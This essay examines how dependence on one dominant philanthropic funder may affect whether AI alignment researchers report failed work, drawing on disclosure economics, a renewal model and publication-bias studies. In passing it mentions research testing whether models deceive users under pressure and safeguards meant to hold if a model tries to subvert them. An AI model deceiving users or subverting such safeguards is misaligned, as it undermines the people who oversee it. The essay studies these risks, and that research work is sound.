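# Funder Dependence and Candor About Failed Work in AI Alignment Research

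## Who pays for alignment research, and what do grantees report?

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend, and how to tell when a system does not. Some of the work is mathematical, but much of it consists of experiments on existing models, such as testing whether a model will deceive its users under pressure or examining its internal activity to learn how it reached an answer. Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes policy, security and the training of new researchers.

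Much alignment research happens inside the companies that build the most capable models. At nonprofits and universities, it is funded largely by gifts, and Coefficient Giving directs more of that money than anyone else. A group that needs the same funder's money next year has an obvious reason to make this year's work look good. It is much harder to tell whether alignment researchers keep quiet about failed projects for that reason. It helps to know first how much of the money comes from one funder, and what funders learn about projects that the public doesn't.

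### The payers

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises wealthy donors. Its staff investigate possible grants and recommend them to the donors, who provide the money. The main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Eight months before the name change, chief executive Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was nearing the level of spending its founders had in mind, and announced a change of direction. Coefficient Giving (2025) attributed the new name to its work with a growing number of other donors, who had provided more than $100 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports a total of over $1 billion for 2025 across all causes, from malaria vaccines to farm animals, including over $200 million from donors other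 than Good Ventures.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other well-known individual donor. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks a panel of recommenders how to divide its money. The Long-Term Future Fund is smaller and considers applications all year round. Hazell (2026) wrote *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* a few weeks after he left Coefficient Giving. He lists half a dozen other funders but still calls his old employer the largest AI safety funder "by a wide margin." He also guesses, after what he says was twenty minutes of work, that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants.

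Governments also pay for alignment research, partly by employing the researchers. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, works on safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to subvert them, a line of work that began at a nonprofit, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). AI companies hire researchers too, and some of the candidates Coefficient Giving tries to recruit as grantmakers could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company. A company researcher who hides a failed project may be a cause for concern, but the pressure comes from an employer rather than from the need to renew a grant. That is a different problem, and the funding shares below leave out company research.

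### How large is the largest share?

Todd (2025) estimated that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures, by way of Open Philanthropy. The estimate appears in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, an essay that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, republished in January 2025. Todd wrote it in a personal capacity and had recently recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The estimate excludes government and company spending. It also counts only Good Ventures' money, so funding from other donors who follow Coefficient Giving's advice would be additional.

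Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, and in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* Todd guesses that many groups doing that work had access to only about 25 percent of the available philanthropic money. This may be a better measure of dependence than the essay's first figure. Todd also estimates that these groups faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants did in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round.

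Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the whole enterprise, reaches a similar estimate. According to Fortune (2025), her research maps an "AI doom" ecosystem of think tanks and nonprofits and traces much of its money to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn. Her October 2026 map attributes about 71 percent of the funding to Coefficient Giving. Because that total includes projected sums as well as money already received, Todd's vaguer figure is a safer guide to who pays today.

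Manifund, a nonprofit that runs its own AI safety grant program, built *Trace*, a database that collects AI safety grants from public sources and sorts them by funder and recipient. It is useful for looking up a particular group but weaker as a basis for estimating funders' market shares, because public sources contain only what funders choose to publish. Shares computed from them would miss private gifts and overstate the share of whichever funder discloses most.

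Todd's figure also covers all of AI safety, and alignment research is a small part of that. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropy for climate change, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about twenty times philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies very roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's own 2024 grants for technical AI safety, the category that contains alignment research, came to $46 million, or roughly 6 to 10 percent of that total. A funder could provide half of all AI safety philanthropy but a much larger or smaller share of the money for technical work. "Over half of philanthropic AI safety money" is the best-supported estimate, and a true figure near three quarters would not be surprising, but neither is an estimate for alignment research alone.

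For candor, a funder's exact share of the money matters less than whether a group could replace it. A funder is dominant here if most grantees in a field could not easily find the money elsewhere after it refused them. By Todd's figures, Coefficient Giving easily meets this definition. It does not really dispute this. In its own article, it describes Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and asks others to come in and correct its blind spots.

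### The largest funder gets larger

Since Todd wrote, Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants have grown from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The increase came after its team published a detailed list of research it wanted to fund. The 2025 total was spread over more than 200 grants, so the average was under $800,000. In the letter that reports these figures, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

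A single grant in July 2026 was larger than the whole technical program of the year before, though it presumably covers several years. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a new research organization, formerly called Sequent, that wants to use AI systems to speed up both alignment theory and rigorous experiments. The grant has a $108 million base and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and on how much computing power the group needs. It was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

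The stated purpose of the funding is to make progress toward alignment "or to find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard," so a discouraging answer would count as a result. The conditions on the extra $52 million concern staff and computers and do not mention favorable findings. On paper, Resolution could conclude that its favored approach does not work and still have done its job, but a young organization with one funder might find that conclusion hard to write down.

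Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. The group hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources once it has shown some success. This gives it a reason to want visible success, though it would have that reason with any number of funders. More generally, among groups that Good Ventures supports, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* puts the share of funding from that one donor at "often 80%," which Todd calls an extreme degree of centralization.

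Two of the best-known organizations in the field were getting little or no money from Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, when Todd wrote. METR, which tests what frontier models can do, had received none recently, and the Center for AI Safety was receiving none, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $1.1 million. A group can also depend on a different main funder. SaferAI, which rates the safety practices of AI companies, depends chiefly on Tallinn, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The article objects to this arrangement because Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies SaferAI rates.

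Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source, and it has occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar to help them get there. The 80 percent figure suggests that many of them had far to go.

### New donors

One hope is that new money will end the dependence. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, which comes to $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. The founders' pledge alone equals about 700 years of funding for a technical safety program of $157 million a year.

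They are also pledges, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. In Pollard's account, the nonprofits preparing for the windfall are ones that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare, and it is unclear how much will reach alignment research. Resolution wrote in its announcement that money from the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit arm, "may soon" arrive. Berger has projected that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, but Stan (2026) stresses in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the projection assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public.

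The list of grants already made is shorter. Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders can share evaluators and split the cost of a project, has decided its first round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had already expanded its earlier round to over $19 million, above its target of $5 million to $15 million. Both help, but the largest new commitment to alignment research described here, Resolution's $160 million, came from the funder that was already dominant. In the same month Berger said of his own organization, "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role." That may prove right, but as of early December 2026 the new wealth has changed expectations much more than it has changed who pays for the research.

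The number of donors could overstate how many independent opinions a research group can get. Coefficient Giving's staff advise more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and a new donor who takes their advice adds money but not a second opinion. A group that made a bad impression on a Coefficient Giving grantmaker might face the same opinion when it approaches one of these donors. Resolution's grant has the same problem on a small scale, since part of the base is for passing on to other researchers. Resolution would look like a new funder to those recipients, but the money would still be Coefficient Giving's. Donors who hire their own evaluators, or use independent advisers such as Longview Philanthropy, would do more for a group worried about depending on one funder's judgment.

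The donors' fortunes may also rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the newly rich employees, have much of their wealth tied to AI. Both men invested early in Anthropic, which gives the suspicion some support, although Moskovitz and Tuna have since moved their stake into a nonprofit. A crash in AI valuations could therefore shrink the wealth of both established and new donors at the same time, just when grantees would want another funder to turn to.

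### One grant, from application to renewal

Most communication between funders and research groups is private. Anyone can read Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), the call for technical safety research behind that year's growth, but a small alignment team that applies sends its proposal to the funder. Hazell gives the best description of what happens next, though he worked on policy grants and the technical team may work differently.

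A grantmaker reads the proposal, investigates, and often tries to change it. The grantmaker may question the team's account of how the work would reduce risk, ask to move money from one project to another, suggest a hire, change the grant's length, or make the second half of the money conditional on milestones. If the result looks good enough, the grantmaker writes a recommendation that in effect argues the team's case to senior colleagues, who have less time and know less about the area. The same grantmaker is often the person who later hears how the project went.

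Public grant entries are usually only a few lines long. An older Open Philanthropy grants page, for example, lists $76,382 for the Eon Essay Contest, with the grant's purpose, its area of work, and a note that it "follows our January 2023 support" for the previous contest. The entry includes nothing about how the previous contest went. The contest is not an alignment project, but entries for alignment grants on the same site are similar. Readers who want to know whether earlier funding achieved anything have to infer it from the fact that more funding followed.

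The funder can learn much more while the grant runs. If half the money depends on milestones, the team has to say whether it met them. Grantmakers also give strategic advice, suggest possible hires and make introductions, and a project's troubles are likely to come up in these conversations even if nobody writes them down. The position is awkward for both sides. Hazell found that a badly worded email from a grantmaker could carry more weight than its sender meant. He also met fewer people trying to fool him than he had expected, and the great majority struck him as relatively honest. That is somewhat encouraging, but grantmakers can't easily tell how many attempts to fool them succeeded.

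When a grant ends, the funder decides whether to give the same group another. A renewal appears as another short entry, but a refusal isn't listed. Even the group may not learn much from a refusal, because Hazell saw plausibly good enough proposals turned down or left in a queue simply because there weren't enough staff to assess them. A team that reported a failure and then lost its funding could easily make the mistake of believing that the report was the reason, and so could its friends at other organizations.

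The grants people hear about afterward are the successes. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a program that trains alignment researchers and now takes around 100 people at a time. Berger describes the grant with justified pride in the Coefficient Giving letter and reports that over 80 percent of the program's alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That figure comes from MATS. Nothing suggests it is wrong, but it shows how a funder can pass a grantee's favorable figure on to the public. A grant of the same size from the same year that came to nothing would probably appear only as a database entry.

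### Reports, postmortems and candor

A grantee report is what a team tells its funder about the work, usually in private, in a document or a phone call. A public postmortem is researchers' published account of what went wrong in their own project. A team might tell its funder everything and publish nothing, which leaves the funder well informed but lets the next team repeat the mistake. Less plausibly, it might publish problems that it had glossed over in its grantee report.

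Candor, in either place, means reporting failures as fully and plainly as successes. A group can fall short of this demanding standard without writing anything false. If a team runs five experiments, describes the two that worked, and mentions the other three as "preliminary," it is reporting selectively, which means presenting the favorable results and omitting or softening the rest. A null result, meaning a study that does not show the effect the researchers looked for, is easy to leave out, although a well-run study with a null result is hardly a failure. Many failures are more mundane, such as code that never worked or the departure of a key person.

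Candor matters more in alignment research than in bridge-building, where anyone can see a collapse. Alignment funders have few independent ways of finding out what worked. Some of the dangers that worry Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* may appear only in the future, which limits useful feedback on whether a strategy is any good. A research program on systems that do not yet exist can look promising for years, and much of what a funder knows about it will come from the researchers.

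Discussions of funding and honesty in AI safety tend to conflate three acts: admitting one's own failure, criticizing the funder, and criticizing AI companies. Admitting failure puts the researcher's reputation at risk and might affect the next grant, but it gives the funder information it should want. A researcher who criticizes a funder may be criticizing the person who decides on the money, and so may self-censor, holding back a remark for fear of the consequences although nobody has asked for silence. Criticizing AI companies offends a third party, which might deny the researcher a future job or access to a model. It could also conceivably displease donors whose wealth comes from those companies. The money from Anthropic's listing increases that worry, even as it reduces dependence on Coefficient Giving. A researcher could be willing to do one of these things and afraid to do another,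 so a public attack on OpenAI is poor evidence that its author would admit to a wasted year.

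## Why might a grantee hide a failure, and does having one main funder matter?

A team that admits a failed project risks losing its next grant, so it has a reason to keep quiet. Economists have a well-known argument that keeping quiet should not help, because a team might as well report a failure if the funder assumes the worst about anything left out. That argument holds only under certain conditions, and alignment research meets few of them.

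### Why silence should give a failure away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box holding between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may withhold it, but may not lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three." If he says "at least six," the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague. Economists call this result unraveling, because the best sellers speak up first, then the next best, until only the worst have any reason to stay silent. Grossman found that this happens even under conditions he deliberately chose to favor silence, with a single seller who would never deal with the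 buyer again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of several pieces of data about his product but cannot falsify them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism," and the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

Suppose a team's proposal promised five experiments and its report describes two. A funder who thought like Milgrom's buyer would assume that the other three had gone as badly as possible. The team would then do better to describe them, even without an audit or a request from the funder, because a mediocre result looks better than the worst possible one.

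Grossman limits his argument to claims that anyone can easily check afterward, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasts these with claims about a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical school to appreciate. An alignment team's report is more like the claim about ulcer research. Milgrom points out that his model assumes a buyer who can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know," which no grantmaker can do.

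Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A busy grantmaker is in much the same position. If a report has room for two results, the team will choose the best two, and the grantmaker can allow for this only if they know how many experiments the team ran.

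### Why silence works anyway

The argument fails when the funder cannot tell whether the team had anything to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price without helping a competitor. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) summarizes the explanation that later economists took from him: some managers have no information, and a manager with bad news can pass for one of them.

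In an invented example, 100 teams have grants. Of these, 40 have a good result, 30 have a bad one, and 30 have nothing yet, perhaps because their computing time arrived late. The funder values a good result at 1 and a bad one at 0. A team with nothing yet is worth about 0.57, the share of good results among the 70 teams that have a result. If the 40 successful teams report and the other 60 stay silent, the funder's best estimate for a silent team is about 0.29. A team hiding a failure benefits from staying silent, because admitting the failure would lower the estimate to 0. The deception harms the teams that have nothing to report, because the funder values them at half of what they are worth.

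A research team can use the same cover in less obvious ways. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) discusses an investment manager who can pretend to have a shorter trading record to leave out years with poor returns. A research group could likewise say that a project started in the spring and not mention two earlier versions that failed. The funder might not find this odd, because research plans often change.

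A grantee may also leave a failure unreported because reporting it takes work. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), which reviews the older literature, a sender will withhold results below some threshold if reporting them is burdensome, even when everyone knows the sender is informed. Writing up a failed experiment properly can take weeks, and a small team may prefer to spend them on the next experiment, so the failure can go unreported even if nobody on the team fears the funder.

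People also seem to be less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what they had not seen, at least until they had received repeated feedback. Senders, on average, predicted receivers' behavior accurately. No careers or friendships were at stake in the game, but a grantmaker's position resembles the version without feedback, because a grantmaker seldom finds out what a team withheld.

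Candor may also depend on how old the failure is. In the model from *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, when evidence carries a date, people disclose bad evidence only once it is too old to lower anyone's opinion of the present. If research groups behave this way, they will write frankly about directions they have already abandoned. Those accounts are still useful to other researchers, but they don't show that a group would be as frank about a project it is now seeking funding for.

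### Can the funder check?

A funder who could verify results would not have to guess what a grantee's silence means, but results in alignment research are unusually hard to verify. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain that researchers cannot safely test a dangerous AI system by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or weaker models with deliberately introduced flaws, and then judge how much the results reveal about the system they care about. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, calls this kind of judgment a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgment about it is systematically flawed.

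In most sciences, later experiments expose many of the mistakes that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because a company might release a dangerous system before anyone discovers that the research used to judge it safe was wrong. They worry mainly about research by AI agents, but they say human research contains undetected errors for the same reasons. They compare the people who would check the agents' work to a funding body evaluating a grant's outputs, and don't expect those people to catch everything.

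A team could more easily hide a weak interpretation of a real experiment than a flawed proof or a program that never ran, because the proof and the program are easy to check. The team might not even know it was hiding anything, since it can sincerely describe a failure as "promising but preliminary" when nobody agrees on what success would look like.

Other researchers could do the checking instead, but they have little reason to. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that independent replications are uncommon in mainstream AI and that researchers gain little from refuting a published result. It proposes that alignment researchers treat every unchallenged safety claim as a possible point of failure and reward verification at least as highly as discovery. Until funders pay for verification, most concealed failures in alignment will probably stay concealed, though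 a more precise estimate is difficult because undiscovered failures can't be counted.

### A model of one admission

We can use a simple model to separate the reasons for hiding a failure. In it, a team's project has failed and its grant is about to end. The team can admit the failure to its funder or hide it. The values below are illustrative and do not come from data.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
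|---|---|---|
| V | What renewal is worth to the team | 100 |
| a | Chance of renewal after an admission | 0.6 |
| s | Chance of renewal after a concealment that the funder misses | 0.8 |
| f | Chance of renewal after a concealment that the funder detects | 0.2 |
| d | Chance that the funder detects a concealment | 0.1 |
| q | Chance of replacing the money elsewhere after a refusal | 0.1 or 0.6 |
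| R | Other benefits of admitting the failure | varies |

A team that conceals does not know whether the funder will find out, so its overall chance of renewal is an average of the two possibilities:

P = (1 − d)s + df = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

If the funder refuses, the team still has a chance q of replacing the money. Concealment is therefore worth V[P + (1 − P)q], and admission is worth V[a + (1 − a)q] plus R. Subtracting one from the other, admission pays when

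R > V(1 − q)(P − a).

The right-hand side is what the team expects to lose by being candid. With one main funder and few other sources of funding, q is 0.1 and the expected loss is 100 × 0.9 × 0.14, or 12.6. With several other funders, q is 0.6 and the expected loss is 5.6. R includes whatever the team gains from honesty apart from renewal, such as the freedom to change direction openly, a clear conscience or the gratitude of the next team that would have tried the same thing. If those gains are worth 10, the team would admit its failure in the field with several funders but not in the field with one main funder. On these numbers, the usual worry about dependence on one funder is correct.

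However, the outside option never makes honesty the better bet for a team that cares only about money. If R is zero, admitting a failure is the better bet only when P is below a, which happens once d exceeds (s − a)/(s − f). That threshold is one third here and does not depend on q. Having more funders reduces what the team stands to lose whether it admits the failure or hides it. To make honesty the better bet, the funder must detect more concealments or treat admissions better.

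Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, studied how an employer should pay a manager who learns early that a project is likely to fail. In the best contract, a manager who gives early warning earns less than one whose project succeeds and more than one whose project fails without warning. The numbers above follow this pattern, because 0.6 lies between 0.8 and 0.2, but concealment still gives the grantee a better chance of renewal than admission does. This is because the alignment funder in this example misses nine concealments out of ten, whereas Levitt and Snyder's employer eventually sees how the project turned out, unless she cancels it. To make up for the missed concealments, the funder would have to raise a to 0.74, so that an admission hardly hurt the chance of renewal.

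The funder could also become more suspicious, as Grossman's buyer would. If it lowered s to just under 0.64, a team would do better to admit a failure even with d at 0.1. But this would also hurt a team with an honest success that the funder can't verify, since its report looks the same as one that successfully hides a failure.

The team also has to rely on its own estimate of a. Suppose the funder would renew 60 percent of candid failures, but the team thinks the figure is 40 percent. With one main funder, the loss the team expects from candor rises from 12.6 to 30.6. Teams could easily make this mistake if refusals come without reasons or result mainly from a shortage of grantmakers. Even a quite tolerant funder could therefore receive reports that hide failures.

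Criticizing the funder differs from admitting a failure because a researcher who keeps a criticism to herself has no failed project for the funder to discover, so d gives her no reason to speak. Her decision depends on how the funder treats critics and whether she could find money elsewhere. Having more funders may therefore encourage criticism of funders more than admissions of failure. For criticism of AI companies, the donor's own investments could matter more than the number of donors.

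### When the other funders hear about it

The other funders have not known about the failure so far, but they would learn of it from a public postmortem. Suppose that publishing one lowers the team's chance of getting other money from 0.6 to 0.3, while concealing the failure keeps the chance at 0.6. Admitting the failure is then worth 100 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 72, and concealing it is worth 100 × (0.74 + 0.26 × 0.6), or 89.6. Candor therefore costs the team 17.6, compared with 12.6 when there was a single funder.

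This comparison is a little unfair to the field with several funders, because a public admission could also put off the few alternatives in a field dominated by one. If it halved the chance of getting money from them from 0.1 to 0.05, the cost in that field would be 14.6, still below the 17.6 with several funders. Assuming that concealment is dangerous doesn't help much either. If every other funder refused a team caught concealing, the cost with several funders would fall to 12.8. The extra funders protect the team only if they don't all react the same way. With the original numbers, they become a disadvantage once a public admission lowers the chance of getting other money below about 0.43.

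Extra funders improve candor only if they judge independently. They can all read the same postmortem, but they must be able to disagree about what it means. One might see a failed interpretability project as proof of poor judgment, while another sees it as a competent test of an idea that turned out to be wrong. If both rely on the same adviser, the team has only one chance to convince someone that the work was competent.

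When Coefficient Giving changed its name, it also began turning its existing programs into funds that several donors could join. Such a fund may bring in more money, but it adds little to q for a team that its staff have just turned down.

### The case for a dominant funder

Research on banks gives some reasons to doubt that having one large funder must be bad for candor. Like grantees, small companies depend on outsiders who know less about their work than they do, and many of them rely heavily on one bank. Boot (2000), in *Relationship Banking*, reviews research on these relationships and finds that a borrower may tell its bank things it would never tell the financial markets. The bank also has reasons to find out more, because as an "enduring and dominant lender" it has a lot of money at stake and can reuse what it learns in later dealings with the same borrower.

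A dominant alignment funder has similar advantages. It might read a team's proposals over several years and notice that a central experiment has disappeared. It also supports other teams working on the same problem, who may know that a method doesn't work. A donor who makes one grant sees much less. In the model, this means a higher d. If a dominant funder detected 30 percent of concealments instead of 10 percent, P would fall to 0.62 and the cost of candor to 1.8, even with q at only 0.1. The cost is 5.6 in the field with several less observant funders. The two costs would be equal if the dominant funder detected about 23 percent of concealments.

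The dominant funder also has more to gain from hearing about failures. Once one team has explained why an approach doesn't work, a funder with many grants in the area can avoid paying other teams to find out the same thing. A small donor with a single grant gains little from the news and may just feel that the money was wasted. The dominant funder should therefore be willing to offer candid teams a better chance of renewal (a higher a).

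Research on bank lending provides some support for the idea that concentration encourages patience. In a study of small businesses, *The Effect of Credit Market Competition on Lending Relationships*, Petersen and Rajan (1995) found that lenders in concentrated markets were more likely to finance companies that had trouble getting credit, because they could expect to share in the later benefits. But the question is unsettled even for banks. Rajan (2003), in *Commentary*, wrote that economists had given contradictory answers about whether competition among lenders helps or harms lending relationships.

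Repeated dealings also let a funder build a reputation for keeping its promises. Levitt and Snyder found that an employer does better if she can commit in advance to continue some projects that she expects to lose money on. Once she hears bad news, she would like to cancel the project, but if she does, nobody can tell whether the manager worked hard on it. Without a commitment, getting honest warnings may reduce the manager's effort so much that she stops asking for them. A philanthropist who plans to make one grant has little reason to keep such a promise. A funder that will deal with the same small field for years has more reason, provided that its grantees can see whether it keeps the promise. They often can't see this because refusals are seldom public.

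The comparison with banks has limits. A bank sees money moving through a borrower's accounts and eventually finds out whether the borrower repays. An alignment funder can look at a budget, but the budget won't show whether an experiment supported its conclusion, so even a dominant funder that wants to know more may be unable to find out.

Boot also describes two problems that can arise between a company and its bank. A bank that knows much more about a borrower than other lenders do can exploit the borrower's difficulty in leaving. If that bank refuses a loan, other lenders wonder why. A refusal from the dominant alignment funder could raise the same doubt among other funders, which would lower q just when the team needs it. A bank can also be too forgiving, and borrowers who expect to renegotiate take less care. Similarly, a funder that renewed every grantee who candidly reported a failure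 would hear about many failures, but more work might have prevented some of them.

A long relationship can give a successful team more reason to hide failures. Sun (2019), in *A Dynamic Model of Censorship*, considers someone who can pay to keep bad news from an evaluator and does so only when this would significantly extend her time in the job. If the bad news is conclusive, she always hides it while her reputation is high, but sometimes or always lets it through once her reputation is below a certain point. A well-regarded alignment group could therefore be less candid than a struggling one, which is a problem for a funder that relies on past reputation to decide whom to trust.

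The theory implies that dependence on one funder is most harmful when the funder has poor information about its grantees and when the grantees doubt that it will tolerate failure, so a dominant funder isn't necessarily a problem. Both conditions are of some concern in alignment research. A funder can ease grantees' doubts by showing what happened to those who admitted failures. Poor information is harder to fix, because it comes partly from the nature of the research.

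### Telling the funder and nobody else

A team may be honest with its grantmaker about a failure and still publish nothing about it. According to Boot, borrowers are candid in private because a public statement reaches both investors and competitors, and a company may want only its investors to know about a problem. A research group similarly can't choose who reads a postmortem. Its readers will include other funders, people it hopes to hire, and the project's critics.

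In the model, a grantee with several funders faces a cost of 5.6 for a private admission and 17.6 for a public one, so publication adds 12. With one dominant funder that already knows about the failure, publication adds only 2, assuming as above that it halves the small chance of getting money elsewhere. Moving from one funder to several could therefore lower the cost of private candor but raise the cost of public candor, which would leave other researchers worse off. Since grantees may admit failures to funders without publishing them, a lack of public postmortems is weak evidence of whether they are deceiving their funders.

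### What evidence could settle

Comparing researchers' published claims with independent records of their work can give a rough idea of how much goes unreported and how often anyone notices. That bears on d, although most such records come from other sciences. Funders' statements show the value of a they intend, and surveys and interviews can suggest what grantees believe it to be. What later happened to groups that admitted failures offers a check on both, but a biased one, because a group that expected to lose its funding would have been less likely to admit anything.

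The same histories can show whether other funders stepped in after an admission, which helps estimate q. Funders' shares of the money are a weaker guide because they do not show whether two funders would make the same decision. Estimating s, the chance of renewal after an undetected concealment, will be much harder because it requires knowing about concealments the funder missed. R may vary so much between researchers that an average would mean little. The most useful comparison would be between renewal rates for teams that admitted failures and similar teams that did not, but only the funders have the records to make it.

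## How accurate are researchers' reports of their own results?

Nobody seems to have compared alignment groups' reports with an independent record of what the groups did. Social scientists have made such comparisons for survey experiments, World Bank projects and Ugandan charities, and their results give a rough idea of how much goes unreported. The reasons are harder to determine. Researchers may leave a failure unreported because they fear the funder, because journals prefer positive results, or because they have lost interest in the work. Adding more funders would address only the first of these reasons.

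### Null results that nobody wrote up

Finding out what is missing from the published record requires a list of every study that researchers ran, and such lists are rare. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found one in the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS). TESS, which the US National Science Foundation supports, pays for survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Scholars review the proposals, and a survey company runs the accepted experiments. TESS had accepted fewer than a quarter of proposals since 2010, and it requires a sample large enough to detect an effect, so its null results are hard to dismiss as poor work.

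The archive held 249 studies from 2002 to 2012. Franco and colleagues excluded seven that had appeared in book chapters and 21 whose results or publication status they could not determine, which left 221. They searched for papers and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. They didn't reanalyze the data because they wanted to know how the researchers saw their own results. By those researchers' accounts, 41 percent of the studies had strong results, 37 percent mixed and 22 percent null.

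About 60 percent of the strong results were published, compared with 20 percent of the null ones. Most of this difference arose before any journal was involved, because researchers never wrote up 65 percent of the null results.

By these percentages there were roughly 30 unwritten null results, and Franco and colleagues received detailed explanations from 26 authors. Fifteen had dropped the project because they thought a null result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Nine had given it a lower priority and turned to other work. The last two had published papers supporting their original hypotheses after using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit. Those two cases are more worrying than the other 24, because a reader of the papers would see only the success.

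The researchers were explaining themselves to fellow academics, and expecting journals to reject the work is a more respectable reason than losing interest in it. More than nine may therefore have lost interest. The study also covers only one kind of research and doesn't examine what the researchers told TESS.

### Are journals to blame?

Among studies that researchers had written up, Franco and colleagues found no significant relationship between the strength of a result and whether it was published. In *Knowledge Production Processes*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023) examined the same question in a later group by surveying people who had applied to TESS between October 2012 and January 2018. They received answers about 544 of 794 proposals. They included rejected applicants because many had run their experiments with other money.

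The table gives the outcomes for researchers who had analyzed their data. "Significant" means the researcher reported a statistically significant result for the main hypothesis.

| Outcome | TESS-funded, significant (61) | TESS-funded, not significant (46) | Declined by TESS, significant (171) | Declined by TESS, not significant (97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never written up | 8% | 28% | 13% | 41% |
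| Written up, not submitted | 0% | 15% | 7% | 13% |
| Submitted, not published | 16% | 11% | 22% | 9% |
| Published | 75% | 46% | 57% | 36% |

Papers submitted by TESS-funded researchers were published at almost the same rate whether their results were significant (82 percent) or not (81 percent). Among submitted papers by applicants TESS had declined, those without a significant result were published at a slightly higher rate than those with one. Moniz and colleagues conclude that publication bias comes from researchers' choices, and suspect that many researchers misjudge what journals will accept.

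This doesn't quite prove that journals treat null results fairly. Authors presumably submitted the null results they had most confidence in, and a journal mildly biased against null results might still accept the best of them. Moniz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) finds strong selection for significant results across the subfields, journals, methods and periods of political science. Randomized experiments, which include TESS studies, were among the few kinds of work associated with greater acceptance of null results, so journals may treat TESS studies better than most. But a study of published articles can't show whether editors rejected the missing null results or authors never submitted them.

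Some evidence from medicine supports blaming authors for unpublished null results. In the medical studies that Franco and colleagues review, journals showed little or no bias against null results, and researchers' most common reason for not publishing them was that they found the results uninteresting.

Researchers seem to approve of null results in principle. Springer Nature's *The state of null results* (2025), a survey of more than 11,000 researchers in 166 countries, found that 98 percent recognized the value of null results, but only 53 percent said they had ever produced one. Some of the others probably work in fields that don't test hypotheses, and some may have forgotten their null results. The respondents came from the publisher's own audience, and the survey did not check their answers against a list of their studies. The survey is useful here mainly because it shows that approval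 of null results is a poor predictor of whether researchers publish them, since nearly everyone approves and a great many null results go unpublished.

This habit can change, though. The share of null results that TESS-funded researchers never wrote up fell from 65 percent in the earlier group to 28 percent in the later one. Moniz and colleagues attribute some of the drop to publicity around the first study and some to the open science movement. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), the published version of their work, describes the tendency as substantially smaller than in the previous decade. Part of the drop may come from a change in measurement. Franco and colleagues had a separate category for mixed results, whereas respondents to the later survey reported only whether their main hypothesis had succeeded. Some results counted as "not significant" in the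 later survey would have counted as mixed in the earlier study, and authors find mixed results easier to write up.

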